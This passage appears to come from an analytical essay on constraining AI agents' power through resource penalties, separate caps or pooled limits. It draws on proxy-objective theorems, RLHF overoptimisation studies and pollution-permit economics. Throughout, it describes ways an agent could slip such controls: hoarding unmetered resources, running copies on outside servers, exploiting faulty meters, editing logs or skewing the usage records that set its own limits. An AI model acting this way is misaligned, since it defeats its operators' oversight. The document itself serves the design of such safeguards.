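The researchers' example is a service that recommends content. People care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the sum of the squares of these four values cannot exceed 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designer measures only revenue and engagement and the minimum for each attribute is zero, the agent raises those two to 7.07 and drives the others to zero, which reduces the total to 14.1. In the researchers' own simulation, the total rose at first, then levelled off and fell below its starting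 value, whichever two attributes the proxy included.

The minimum may be tolerable, but a second theorem states when the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any level of human welfare, however low, optimising an incomplete proxy will push welfare to that level or lower if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds exactly when, for every level of welfare, the possible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad. This is guaranteed if there are diminishing returns, each attribute contributes separately to welfare and to the use of capacity, and each extra unit of an attribute takes at least some fixed positive amount of capacity.

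The model applies to an agent's power if we treat "how little of resource $k$ the agent holds" as one of the attributes. If resource $k$ is unmeasured and more of it always helps with the task, then by the first theorem the agent ends up with as much of it as it can get. This applies to both designs, since an unmeasured resource has zero weight in a score and no limit under caps.

However, the theorem assumes that giving up an omitted attribute always makes room for more of what the proxy rewards. A meter on another resource can break this assumption. In the two-job example, compute use doesn't grow without end even when the compute meter fails. Under caps it stops at 80 GPU-hours, when the agent runs out of credentials, and under the aggregate limit it stops at 173. Neither design would restrain a copy of the agent that ran on a stranger's server with its own accounts, because none of the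 four meters would detect it.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to require the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, provided that the proxy values the measured attributes correctly. They concede that this is hard to build, because the set of attributes to leave alone is large and partly unknown. For an agent's resources, a designer can get closer to this by forbidding every resource that isn't on the list, which amounts to a separate cap of zero on each one. A designer can also add this rule to a score. It works only to the extent that the agent's software can recognise and block unlisted resources.

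The other remedy is to update the proxy regularly. An off switch alone isn't enough, because in the worst case the robot does so much damage for so little gain that the best choice is to turn it off immediately. But if the robot doesn't waste resources, a designer can guarantee some improvement by measuring the attributes that matter most at the moment and revising the list as conditions change. This also requires that the robot not change the world faster than people can respond and not interfere with the revisions. An operator who reviews an agent's list of metered resources once a year may respond too slowly.

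A more recent model supports limiting what an agent can do over trying to perfect its objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers agents that maximise a fixed reward based only on outcomes. Under its conditions, random behaviour is harmless because causing a catastrophe takes skill, but a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause one unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The paper also proves that limiting capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and gives valuable results.

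This bears on the choice between penalties and caps, although the model doesn't compare them. A scalar penalty is part of the reward, so a designer who relies on it still needs the reward to be right. Separate caps or an aggregate limit can reduce what the agent can do even if the reward is wrong, provided outside software enforces them. Both fail if the agent's abilities don't depend much on the metered resources.

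### Separate limits on imperfect reward models

Language-model training provides experimental evidence on Goodhart's law. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that score highly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) describes an experimental set-up by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that makes the reward model's errors visible. A large "gold" reward model labels the data in place of people, and a smaller proxy model learns from those labels. As training raises the proxy's score, the gold score rises at first and then falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still treats this overoptimisation as a central concern.

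Developers often combine several reward models in a weighted sum, which has the same form as a power score. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues compared such a sum with a separate constraint on each model in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024). They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how closely the line's wording matched a reference answer, and the other whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question.

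Training on either reward alone raised quality up to a turning point, called the proxy point, and then lowered it. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of thresholds differed from the two proxy points found separately, and using the joint pair gave better results. Setting each resource cap without considering the others could likewise give worse results.

The researchers then tried several ways of using the thresholds. Two of them kept the model as close as possible to its original behaviour. The first required each reward to reach at least its threshold, and the second held each reward at its threshold. Both beat the weighted sum, even though the researchers allowed as many runs for tuning the weights as for finding the thresholds. The second method did slightly better than the first, and it was also more stable than the weighted sum when training lasted three times as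 long.

The version most like a power cap maximised the weighted sum while keeping each reward below its threshold. It stayed within the limits but did worse than the other two constrained methods, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. The study therefore supports separate targets more clearly than separate ceilings. Quality levelled off early when the thresholds were 10% too low, and the model optimised the rewards past the point where they were useful when the thresholds were 10% too high.

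The evidence is limited in other ways. "Quality" was an average of six automatic measures of wording and variety, and no people rated the answers. The researchers chose this average because both rewards would eventually diverge from it. Most of the experiments used only two rewards. In a smaller test with three, a method that searched for the thresholds during a single run beat the tuned weighted sum while using a third as much total training. All the methods needed some access to the true measure of quality, which a designer who wants to limit an agent's power may not have.

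### A steady reading can hide a changing quantity

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) re-implemented the constrained method with a single learned reward model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model using proxy reward models of three sizes, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The constraint kept the proxy score near its threshold, but the gold score continued to change. They conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimisation begins.

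Similarly, under a compute cap, the meter reading could stay at 40 GPU-hours while the agent found more and more ways to use compute that the meter missed. The meter in the two-job example, which records only half the compute used, is a mild case because its error is constant and one recalibration would fix it. A meter whose error grows as the agent adapts would need repeated checks.

Dai and colleagues trace much of the problem to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. When an answer contained only words that were plausible given that data, the proxy agreed with the gold model about which of two answers was better 75.9% of the time. For other answers they agreed 58.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Dai and colleagues' method gives the lowest possible value to any step outside the range of that data, and in their tests it avoided overoptimisation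 better than the constrained method did. A designer could similarly block any type of transaction on which nobody has tested the resource meter.

Another approach is to measure one quantity with several meters. Coste and colleagues found that, with the standard training algorithm, training against a conservative combination of several reward models always reduced overoptimisation compared with using a single model. One such combination takes the lowest of the models' scores. The equivalent for a resource is to compare the highest of several readings with the cap, so that one meter that reads low doesn't make the agent's use seem lower than it is. But Dai and colleagues found that ensembles still failed when all the models overrated the same unfamiliar answers.

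Later work on alignment has kept separate constraints. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF, in which one model scores an answer's helpfulness and another scores its harmfulness. Training then maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. A successor replaces the limit on average harm with a high-confidence guarantee. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that starts only at the limit. These changes can enforce the limit more reliably during training, but they can't correct a harm model that gives a dangerous answer a low score.

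Results in this field can look better than they are if researchers use the same learned models for training and evaluation. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) sets a minimum for helpfulness and maximises safety. Training cut the estimated shortfall in helpfulness from 0.239 to 0.0006, but the estimate comes from learned reward scores. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, reduce the oscillation of multipliers by anticipating the next update. They report higher helpfulness and safety than the standard method, but they also evaluate the answers with the proxy models. These experiments test whether training can meet a constraint on measured scores, not whether those scores are accurate.

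*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the final system with adversarial prompts, safety tests and human judgements not used in training. An operator could check a compute cap by comparing the agent's own logs with the cloud provider's bill. Separate caps make a discrepancy easier to trace because the operator can check one resource at a time, whereas a single total doesn't show which meter is wrong.

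## What unintended trade-offs does each design allow?

Even with accurate measurements and a well-chosen penalty or caps, an agent can make trade-offs that its designer would have rejected. A scalar penalty lets the agent gain power whenever the extra task reward outweighs the penalty. Separate caps let it use any amount of each resource below the cap without penalty, and they don't account for what the resources can do in combination.

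### What a large reward can buy

Under a scalar penalty, an agent accepts any plan whose extra task reward exceeds the extra penalty. If the penalty is 2 per GPU-hour and 1 per contact, a project that takes 400 GPU-hours and 100 contacts incurs a penalty of 900. The agent will take the project for a task reward of 1,000, even though it needs ten times as much compute as the cap in the two-job example allows. If doing nothing earns zero and uses no power, and no plan earns more than $R_{\max}$, the agent will still never accept a power score above $R_{\max}/c$, but this limit rises with $R_{\max}$.

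It also rises with the units in which the designer happens to count reward. If every task reward becomes ten times as large, the agent's objective is

$$10\,R(\pi) - c\sum_i w_i x_i(\pi) \;=\; 10\Big[ R(\pi) - \frac{c}{10}\sum_i w_i x_i(\pi) \Big]$$

The 10 outside the bracket doesn't affect which policy is best, so the change has the same effect as dividing the penalty by ten. In the two-job example with diminishing returns, the original penalty holds the agent at 8 jobs of each kind and 40 GPU-hours. After the change, the agent does 15.2 analysis jobs and 12.5 outreach jobs, using 73 GPU-hours. With no penalty, it would use 77. A programmer who starts recording revenue in cents instead of dollars multiplies the reward by a hundred, and may not know that the power penalty exists.

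Under caps, scaling up the reward doesn't change the agent's plan, because the shadow prices rise in proportion. Scale can still affect the agent while it is learning the price, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. When they trained simulated robots with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, the runs differed dramatically, and at the largest scale the price had not finished rising. Rebalancing the reward and cost terms at every update made the runs nearly identical. The scale of the reward doesn't affect an aggregate limit either, so a power penalty's sensitivity to scale comes from using a penalty instead of a limit, not from combining the resources into one measure.

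OpenAI introduced *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for testing safe learning, with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and accepting the fines. The company reported seeing this kind of behaviour in agents trained without constraints. OpenAI preferred to choose an acceptable collision rate and adjust the fine until the car met it.

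### Who notices when a limit loosens

*Position* also argues that caps make developers easier to hold accountable. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement just as raising a cap does, but it can pass for routine tuning. For example, if a classifier is supposed to have no fairness gap, developers using a penalty can accept a small gap in return for accuracy and then report only the accuracy. A cap is a claim about the system that is either true or false, so other people can check it and object when someone changes it.

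This is a good argument for stating a level, though a developer who uses a penalty could also publish a target and report how much the agent used. It also favours separate caps over an aggregate limit, because lowering a weight loosens an aggregate limit without changing the stated number, much as the mistaken weight on credentials did earlier. An auditor would therefore have to understand the weights and watch them for changes. Most people can judge whether 20 credentials is too many, but they would need the formula to interpret a score of 3.6.

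### Free use below a cap

Caps give the agent no reason to conserve resources below the limit. With 8 jobs of each kind, it has 60 dollars and 4 credentials left over, and it will use them for any gain. It would buy a 60-dollar subscription to add 0.01 points to the task, or collect four more passwords to make a failure very slightly less likely. A scalar penalty of 0.001 points per dollar would prevent the subscription purchase.

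The agents that Lamb and colleagues trained with budget-based rewards generally used more steps and tokens when the stated budget was larger, most clearly on hard tasks. The number of app requests changed much less with the budget and depended mainly on task difficulty. Higher resource use generally went with more tasks solved, so the extra steps and tokens weren't necessarily wasted. Still, a designer who rounds a cap up as a precaution should expect an agent to use some of the difference.

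Tighter caps help only if the agent's needs are steady. If an agent needs 16 credentials on most days and 20 on busy ones, a cap of 20 leaves it with four spare credentials most of the time, unless someone resets the cap every day.

### Money and access together

Some resources are much more dangerous together than apart. An agent with passwords to a company's customer records but no money may have nowhere to put the data. With money and no passwords, it can rent servers but has no data to put on them. Suppose, then, that harm is the product of money and access, each measured as a fraction of its cap:

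$$h = \frac{x_1}{b_1} \cdot \frac{x_3}{b_3}$$

Separate caps let the agent reach both limits at once, for a harm of 1. If the designer instead limits the sum of the two fractions to 1, their product, the harm, is at most 0.25, when each is one half. If harm is the product of all four resources' fractions, a sum of 1 allows at most $(1/4)^4 = 1/256$, while separate caps still allow 1.

The designer could shrink the caps until they gave the same guarantee, for example by halving both. But that would forbid an agent with 80% of the money and 20% of the access, whose harm is only 0.16. Within the original caps, the combinations with a harm of 0.25 or less cover an area of $\frac14 + \frac14 \ln 4 \approx 0.60$. The limit on the sum permits an area of 0.5, or 84% of these safe combinations, while the best pair of smaller caps permits 0.25, or 42%. If the danger lies in combinations, the limit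 on the sum is therefore less restrictive than equally safe caps.

This advantage depends on a strict limit on the sum. If that limit is $L$, harm can reach $(L/2)^2$. At $L = 2$, the lowest limit that lets the agent use both caps in full, harm can again reach 1. Such a limit also lets the agent exceed either cap by using less of the other resource. A designer can prevent this by keeping the caps alongside the limit on the sum.

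The scalar penalty does not share this advantage. If harm is the product of money and credentials, an extra credential does more harm when the agent has more money, but a weighted sum adds the same penalty for it regardless. If each resource is worth more to the agent than the penalty it adds, the agent acquires both.

A designer who knows which combination of resources is dangerous can also limit the product of those resources directly. Four resources form six pairs, four groups of three and one group of four, so covering every combination would take eleven more limits. A single limit on the sum restrains every combination, including those the designer hasn't thought of.

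### Averages, runs and totals

If a cap of 40 GPU-hours applies to the average across runs, an agent can use nothing in half its runs and 80 GPU-hours in the other half. In the two-job example, the agent would do worse this way, because its plans would be worth 0 and 160, an average of 80, while using 40 GPU-hours every time is worth 104. But uneven use can benefit the agent if jobs are worth more in some runs than in others. Suppose they are worth twice as much in half the runs, and every cap except the one on compute applies to each run separately. The agent then does best by using 56 to 72 GPU-hours in the valuable runs and 8 to 24 in the others. A cap on the average therefore restrains the agent least in the runs where it has the most to gain.

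The same problem appears in language models. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls it "safety compensation". In its example, a model's answers to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and 5, and any score above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets an average limit of zero even though its second answer is unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned a model whose average was already under the limit, though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average made it no safer. Training that penalised each unsafe answer and gave no credit for safe ones led to fewer unsafe answers. They aim for safety on nearly all prompts because they consider it extremely hard to find a model that is safe on every prompt.

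Averages can also hide violations during training. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) uses the term "error cancellations" for guarantees that let caution in one round of learning make up for a violation in another. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that an algorithm can have a perfect record by this measure while every second round is unsafe. The alternative they study adds up only the excesses:

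$$\sum_k \big( x_k - b \big) \qquad \text{becomes} \qquad \sum_k \max\big( 0,\; x_k - b \big)$$

If the agent's policies alternate between 0 and 80 GPU-hours for 100 rounds under a cap of 40, the first sum is zero and the second is 2,000. For small, finite problems, Müller and his co-authors give a primal-dual method whose average excess per round shrinks towards zero. But here $x_k$ is the policy's expected use in round $k$. A single policy that uses either 0 or 80 GPU-hours with equal probability has an expected use of 40, so it still counts as fully compliant.

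To rule out the coin toss, the designer has to limit what happens in each run, over many runs or at each moment.

| Limit applies to | What it still permits | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| The average over runs | Very high use in some runs | Costs that matter only in total, such as electricity |
| Each run | The full amount again in every run | Compute for one task |
| A running total | The whole allowance in one run | Money, contacts |
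| The amount held at one time | Any number of items, one after another | Credentials, processors |

*CLARA* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) combines different kinds of limits in one constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) that shares a mobile network's capacity among services. Users' dissatisfaction can vary from second to second as long as its expected total, with later seconds counting for less, stays below a limit. The total bandwidth allocated can never exceed the available 100 megabits per second, so the software replaces any decision over that limit with the nearest one within it.

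Spending needs a running total because spent money isn't recovered when a run ends. An agent capped at 300 dollars per run can spend 300,000 dollars in a thousand runs. It can also multiply its budget by delegating, if each helper gets a new 300 dollars. Ye and Tan prevent this multiplication through delegation by requiring the helpers' budgets to add up to no more than the parent's. This rule is harder to enforce when programs crash and retry, since two processes may each count the same money as available. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) therefore treats a budget as something a program can move but not copy, even while recovering from a crash.

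The number of credentials an agent holds at one time usually matters more than the number it has ever used. The 16 jobs in the example each take one credential, so an agent that does them one after another and returns each credential could complete the plan under a limit of one at a time. A cap of 20 per run would let it keep all 16 until the end. The lower limit works only if returning a credential ends the access. An agent that has copied a database or created a second account keeps much of what the credential gave it.

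Contacts are more like money, because an agent can't undo contacting someone. A cap of 24 people per run allows up to 2,400 people in a hundred runs. A running total should count different people, perhaps over a month or a year. Otherwise, a useful agent would eventually reach its limit.

Compute may need two limits, one on total GPU-hours and one on how many GPUs an agent can use at once. An agent could use 40 GPU-hours by running one GPU for 40 hours or 2,400 GPUs for a minute, and the latter lets it run many copies of itself simultaneously.

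### Caps that make a task impossible

Separate caps can together make a task impossible, especially if different people set them, even though an agent can always stay under every cap by doing nothing. Suppose the agent in the example has to complete 18 jobs. Each cap allows this on its own. But the contacts cap allows only 8 outreach jobs, so at least 10 must be analysis jobs, which brings the total to 48 GPU-hours when the compute cap is 40. The agent can complete at most 16 jobs. Raising the compute cap to 48 or the contacts cap to 32 would make all 18 possible, but whoever set either cap might see nothing wrong with it.

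Pooling makes such conflicts less likely. Under the aggregate limit of 3.6, the agent can finish the task by doing 18 analysis jobs, with a score of 3.3. But this uses 72 GPU-hours, so the designer has given up the compute cap of 40 without deciding to. If the agent really should have no more than 40 GPU-hours, leaving the task unfinished is the right result.

How the agent handles an impossible task depends on how the designer enforces the caps. If outside software stops it at each cap, it completes at most 16 jobs. If only a finished set of 18 jobs counts, every plan is worth zero, so the agent has no reason to save the resources it can't use productively.

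If the agent learns prices instead, with the 18 jobs as a further constraint, the prices never settle. For any number of analysis jobs $u$ and outreach jobs $v$,

$$(18 - u - v) + \tfrac14\,(4u + v - 40) + \tfrac14\,(3v - 24) = 2$$

The brackets are the shortfall in jobs, the excess compute and the excess contacts. Since the total is always positive, at least one constraint is always violated and its price rises at the next update. The same weighted sum of the three prices grows by at least $2\eta$ every round, where $\eta$ is the step size, so it has no upper bound. *Position* notes that a multiplier that never stops growing is a useful warning that a constraint can't be met. The usual convergence guarantees don't apply. For example, the one by Müller and colleagues assumes Slater's condition, which conflicting constraints can't satisfy.

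When the reward only discourages overspending, the scoring rule determines whether the agent gives up or breaks the cap. Lamb and colleagues compared several such rules. Under one, any overspending scores −1, so an agent does better by failing within its budget than by succeeding over it. Another gives zero for both overspending and failure, which leaves the agent indifferent between them. A third deducts at most 1 from a reward of 1 for success, so finishing over budget never scores worse than failing within it, and usually scores better. An agent trained under this third rule learns to exceed the cap and accept the deduction when that helps it finish. Agents without budget training often overspend as well. With nothing to stop them at the limit, the larger of the two models without this training stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs.

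## Should limits be pooled when the value of each resource is unknown?

A designer usually must set an agent's limits before knowing what the next task will need. One task may need far more compute than expected, and the next may need more contacts. Separate caps can't adjust to this, but an aggregate limit lets the agent shift its allowance to whichever resource it needs more. Environmental economists have studied the same choice for pollution. *Multipollutant Markets* (Montero, 2001) examines whether a regulator who doesn't know firms' costs should let permits for different pollutants trade at a fixed rate or keep the markets separate. The answer depends on whether the marginal cost curve or the marginal benefit curve is steeper.

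### Two pollutants and one surprise

A pollution permit allows its holder to emit a set amount, such as one tonne. The regulator fixes the number of permits, and firms trade them. Firms that can cut emissions cheaply do so and sell their spare permits to firms that can't. Marginal abatement cost is the cost of cutting one more tonne, which usually rises because firms make the cheapest cuts first. Marginal benefit is the harm prevented by cutting one more tonne, which usually falls as the air gets cleaner. Ideally, firms cut emissions until marginal abatement cost equals marginal benefit.

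In an invented example, the firms in a city would together emit 40 tonnes of soot and 40 tonnes of nitrogen oxides without regulation. For each pollutant, the regulator expects the marginal cost of cutting $q$ tonnes to be $40 + 4q$ dollars and the marginal benefit to be $140 - q$ dollars. Both equal 120 dollars when firms cut 20 tonnes, so the regulator issues permits for the remaining 20 tonnes of each pollutant.

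Cutting soot then turns out to cost 12 dollars more per tonne than expected, and cutting nitrogen oxides 12 dollars less. With separate markets, firms still cut 20 tonnes of each, at a marginal cost of 132 dollars for soot and 108 dollars for nitrogen oxides. If a permit for one pollutant also covers the other, firms trade until the marginal costs are equal. They cut 17 tonnes of soot and 23 of nitrogen oxides, and the last tonne of each costs 120 dollars.

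The saving falls from 24 dollars per tonne to zero over this shift, so moving three tonnes saves $3 \cdot 12 = 36$ dollars. But the extra soot does more harm than the cut in nitrogen oxides prevents. The marginal harm of soot rises from 120 to 123 dollars while that of nitrogen oxides falls to 117, an average difference of 3 dollars over three tonnes, or 9 dollars in total. Pooling the permits therefore gains 27 dollars.

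Now suppose harm rises more steeply, so that the marginal benefit of cutting emissions is $240 - 6q$. The best expected cut is still 20 tonnes, and firms make the same trade.

| | Harm rises gently | Harm rises steeply |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of marginal cost | 4 | 4 |
| Slope of marginal benefit, ignoring its sign | 1 | 6 |
| Cost saved by trading | $36 | $36 |
| Harm added by trading | $9 | $54 |
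| Net effect of pooling | +$27 | −$18 |

The general result takes only a few more steps. Let $C$ be the slope of marginal cost and $B$ the slope of marginal benefit, both written as positive numbers, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the surprises in the two costs. Trading closes a gap of $|e_1 - e_2|$ between the marginal costs. Each tonne that firms shift narrows the gap by $2C$, so they shift

$$\delta = \frac{|e_1 - e_2|}{2C}$$

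tonnes. This saves $C\delta^2$ in costs and adds $B\delta^2$ in harm, for a net gain of

$$(C - B)\,\delta^2$$

*Markets for Environmental Protection* (Montero, 2004) shows that pooling is better than separate markets when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and worse when it is less steep. This holds in the symmetric case, where the slopes are the same for both pollutants and the surprises are independent. If each surprise has variance $V$, and marginal cost and marginal benefit have slopes $C$ and $B$, the average gain from pooling is $V(C-B)/2C^2$.

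Pooling can lose much more than it can gain. For a given $B$, the average gain is highest at $C = 2B$, where it is $V/8B$. This maximum is 18 dollars in the example with gently rising harm. If marginal cost were much flatter, with a slope of 0.6, small surprises would cause large trades, and pooling would lose 80 dollars on average.

### Where a fixed charge fits in

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compared a tax on each unit with a fixed quantity and found that the tax is better when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit. He added that prices can apparently be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can. The tax corresponds to a scalar penalty, and the fixed quantity to a cap.

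*Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* (Williams, 2002) compares taxes, separate limits and pooled permits in one model. Suppose the cost of cutting each pollutant is equally likely to be 12 dollars higher or lower than expected. If both costs rise together, firms have no reason to trade soot for nitrogen oxides, so pooled permits have the same effect as separate ones. A tax of 120 dollars per tonne still lets firms cut less of both. The table gives each instrument's average gain over separate limits.

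| | Harm rises gently | Harm rises steeply |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | +$27 | −$18 |
| Pooled permits | +$13.50 | −$9 |
| Separate limits | 0 | 0 |

Williams proves that pooled permits always rank between a tax and separate permits when the harm from one pollutant doesn't depend on the amount of the other. In his symmetric model with $N$ pollutants, pooling has $(N-1)/N$ of the tax's gain or loss relative to separate permits, or three quarters with four pollutants. Under those conditions, an aggregate limit needs some other justification, such as the danger that a large reward leads an agent to acquire a large amount of power under a fixed penalty.

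Pooling can be the best of the three if two pollutants are worse together. If each extra tonne of one raises the marginal harm of the other by $D$, the net gain from trading becomes $(C - B + D)\,\delta^2$, because trading makes one amount larger and the other smaller, which avoids some of the combined harm. With steeply rising harm and $D = 3$, pooled permits gain 4.50 dollars on average, while the tax still loses 18. If only the total amount matters, as with greenhouse gases from different places, $D$ equals $B$ and pooling is always better than separate limits. If more of one pollutant makes the other less harmful, $D$ is negative and the case for pooling is weaker.

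A designer can also charge for one resource and cap another. Stranlund and Son (2015), in *Prices versus Quantities versus Hybrids in the Presence of Co-pollutants*, find that the usual slope rule for one pollutant still applies if a fixed number of permits controls the other. A tax on the other pollutant shifts the rule towards a quantity limit on the first if cutting one makes the other cheaper to cut, so that their emissions tend to move together. Compute and money move together in the two-job example, so a designer who charges for money without capping it has an extra reason to cap compute, because swings in compute would also cause swings in spending.

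### From tonnes to credentials

The model carries over to an agent as follows.

| Pollution | AI agent |
|---|---|
| Cutting emissions | Using less of a resource than it would without limits |
| Marginal abatement cost | Task value lost by giving up one more unit |
| Marginal benefit | Harm avoided by giving up one more unit |
| Cost surprise | A task that needs more or less of a resource than the designer expected |
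| Separate markets | Separate caps |
| Pooled permits | Aggregate limit |
| Tax | Scalar penalty |

The theorem then favours an aggregate limit over separate caps when the agent's needs are uncertain and the harm per unit grows slowly, and separate caps when it grows quickly. The choice depends on this rate of growth, not on how large the harm is. If every credential does a lot of harm but the tenth does no more than the first, $B$ is zero, though the designer should still give credentials a high weight or a tight limit. If three credentials are harmless but a fourth lets the agent approve its own requests, $B$ is very large around the fourth. Weitzman gives the example of a river in which a little more pollution makes the water unfit for swimming, and he advises against using prices near such a point.

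Money and compute are better suited to pooling because one more dollar or GPU-hour usually adds about as much harm as the last, at least over a modest range. Money and access are more dangerous together, which also favours pooling, but a steep rise in harm from access alone can outweigh this.

How task value grows with resource use matters just as much. If returns are constant, as in the original two-job example, a small difference in value can lead the agent to use the whole aggregate limit on one kind of job. If returns diminish quickly, the agent's trades stay small.

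Without uncertainty, pooling has no advantage. As Montero notes, a regulator who knows all the costs and benefits can set the right limit in each market and needs no trading between them. An agent that processes the same kind of invoice every day is close to this case, as is one whose operator reviews each task and resets the caps before it starts. Frequent revision doesn't always help, though. In the related comparison of prices with quantities, *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (Pizer and Prest, 2016) finds that if politics partly drives the updates, the better choice depends on how large this political noise is compared with real changes in costs and benefits. An operator who raises caps whenever a deadline is near adds similar noise.

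### Weak enforcement favours separate limits

Montero also found that incomplete enforcement reduces the advantage of pooling. In his model, the regulator can measure a firm's emissions only during a costly inspection, so it inspects a random share of the firms that report compliance. A firm caught cheating pays a fine and must comply in the next period, after which it may cheat again. Let $\gamma$ be the share of these potential cheats that comply at any given time, with $\gamma = 1$ standing for full enforcement. Pooling is then worthwhile only if

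$$C > (2 - \gamma)\,B$$

If each firm has a one-in-four chance of an inspector's visit per period, Montero's formula gives $\gamma = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2$, so marginal cost has to be 1.8 times as steep as marginal benefit.

Weak enforcement reduces the expected cost savings from pooling more than it reduces the added harm, because it multiplies the savings by $\gamma$ and the harm by $\gamma(2-\gamma)$. With a cost slope of 4, a benefit slope of 3 and the same surprises as before, pooling under full enforcement ($\gamma = 1$) saves 18 dollars and adds 13.50 dollars in harm on average. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it saves 9 dollars and adds 10.13 dollars in harm, so the regulator should keep the markets separate.

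Pooling limits adds less flexibility when enforcement is weak, because cheating already makes separate limits flexible. When cutting a pollutant costs more than expected, more firms break the rules, so firms cut less where cutting is most expensive. Montero gives this explanation for the similar comparison of taxes and permits, where weak enforcement makes permits behave more like a tax.

This matters for agents that learn to respect a budget but can overspend, such as those that Lamb and colleagues trained. It matters less if outside software blocks every request above the cap. The factor $2 - \gamma$ doesn't transfer to AI agents, since it describes a population of firms that an inspector visits at random. Weak enforcement should still be a reason not to pool limits.

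### The best exchange rate isn't the ratio of harms

A designer who pools resources has to choose an exchange rate between them. Holland and Yates (2015), in *Optimal trading ratios for pollution permit markets*, show that the ratio of harms is the right rate when the regulator knows all the costs, but is generally wrong otherwise. Under that ratio, a credential that does five times as much harm as a GPU-hour gets five times the weight.

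In the example, a unit of emissions from source 1 does 10 units of harm, and a unit from source 2 does 12. The regulator knows the cost of cutting emissions at source 1, but the cost at source 2 is equally likely to be high or low. There are 18 permits in total. The last column gives the average loss compared with a regulator who knew the costs in advance.

| Trading rule | Permits per unit, source 1 | Permits per unit, source 2 | Harm if costs are low | Harm if costs are high | Average loss |
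|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of harms | 0.92 | 1.10 | 196 | 196 | 7.38 |
| One for one | 1 | 1 | 193 | 203 | 7.25 |
| Best ratio | 0.96 | 1.04 | 193.9 | 199.3 | 7.06 |

Trading at the ratio of harms keeps total harm the same whatever the costs turn out to be. But when cutting emissions is expensive, it is worth accepting somewhat more harm. The best ratio allows this by giving source 2 a cheaper rate, because source 2 emits most when permits are expensive. Even one-for-one trading, which ignores the difference in harm, does better here than trading at the ratio of harms.

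Holland and Yates simulated carbon trading among the industrial sectors of China, Europe, the United States and South and South-East Asia. The best trading ratios reduced the loss by between 0.13% and 4.5% when all four regions had equally uncertain costs, and by up to 22% when only China's costs were uncertain. To find these ratios, a regulator needs to know both the average and the variance of each source's costs.

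For an agent, the equivalent adjustment would be to lower the weight on any resource it uses most when the aggregate limit is most restrictive. A designer should be wary of this, because the regulator treats a high permit price as evidence that cutting emissions is expensive, whereas an agent may want more compute because its reward is wrong. Holland and Yates also warn that setting a different rate for each source gives firms a reason to lobby for a better one. Similarly, an agent that can influence the usage records its designer uses to estimate the weights could obtain lower weights for itself.

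### One agent that may influence its own measurements

Weitzman's basic model has a single producer, so having one agent instead of many firms doesn't invalidate the slope rule. But it does remove some benefits of a market. A regulator can see from permit prices when cutting emissions has become expensive, but nobody can look up an agent's shadow prices. Weitzman also finds that prices work better with many independent producers, because a common price shifts production to those with the lowest costs.

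A single agent's resources are also more closely connected than two groups of factories. An agent that can buy partial results needs money more when it has less compute, whereas the derivation above assumes that cutting soot doesn't affect the cost of cutting nitrogen oxides. If giving up one unit of a resource raises the marginal cost of giving up the other by $K$, then $C - K$ replaces $C$ throughout. The table uses the slopes from the gentle case, 4 and 1, and the same opposite surprises of 12.

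| $K$ | Units shifted | Net gain from pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | +27 |
| 2 | 6 | +36 |
| 3 | 12 | 0 |
| 3.25 | 16 | −64 |

Williams expects pooling to be more attractive when one resource can easily replace the other. In the straight-line model, this is true only while $C - K$ is more than twice $B$. Below that threshold, easier replacement makes pooling do worse.

The theorem also assumes that firms' costs are real losses to society. If only half of an agent's measured task value benefits people, pooling saves only half as much as it seems to, and is justified only if $C$ is more than twice $B$.

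The analogy is weakest on measurement. In Montero's model of enforcement, an inspection always reveals a firm's true emissions, but real regulators often can't measure emissions directly. Santiago in Chile set up a permit market for about 600 sources of airborne particles, and its regulator estimated each source's maximum emissions from details such as its size and fuel. In *Pollution markets with imperfectly observed emissions*, Montero finds that when the regulator sees only each firm's equipment, fixed standards can lead to lower emissions than permits and be better overall. Permits leave firms more freedom to change what the regulator can't see. An agent under an aggregate limit can likewise exploit a faulty meter, and unlike most factories, it may be able to edit the logs.

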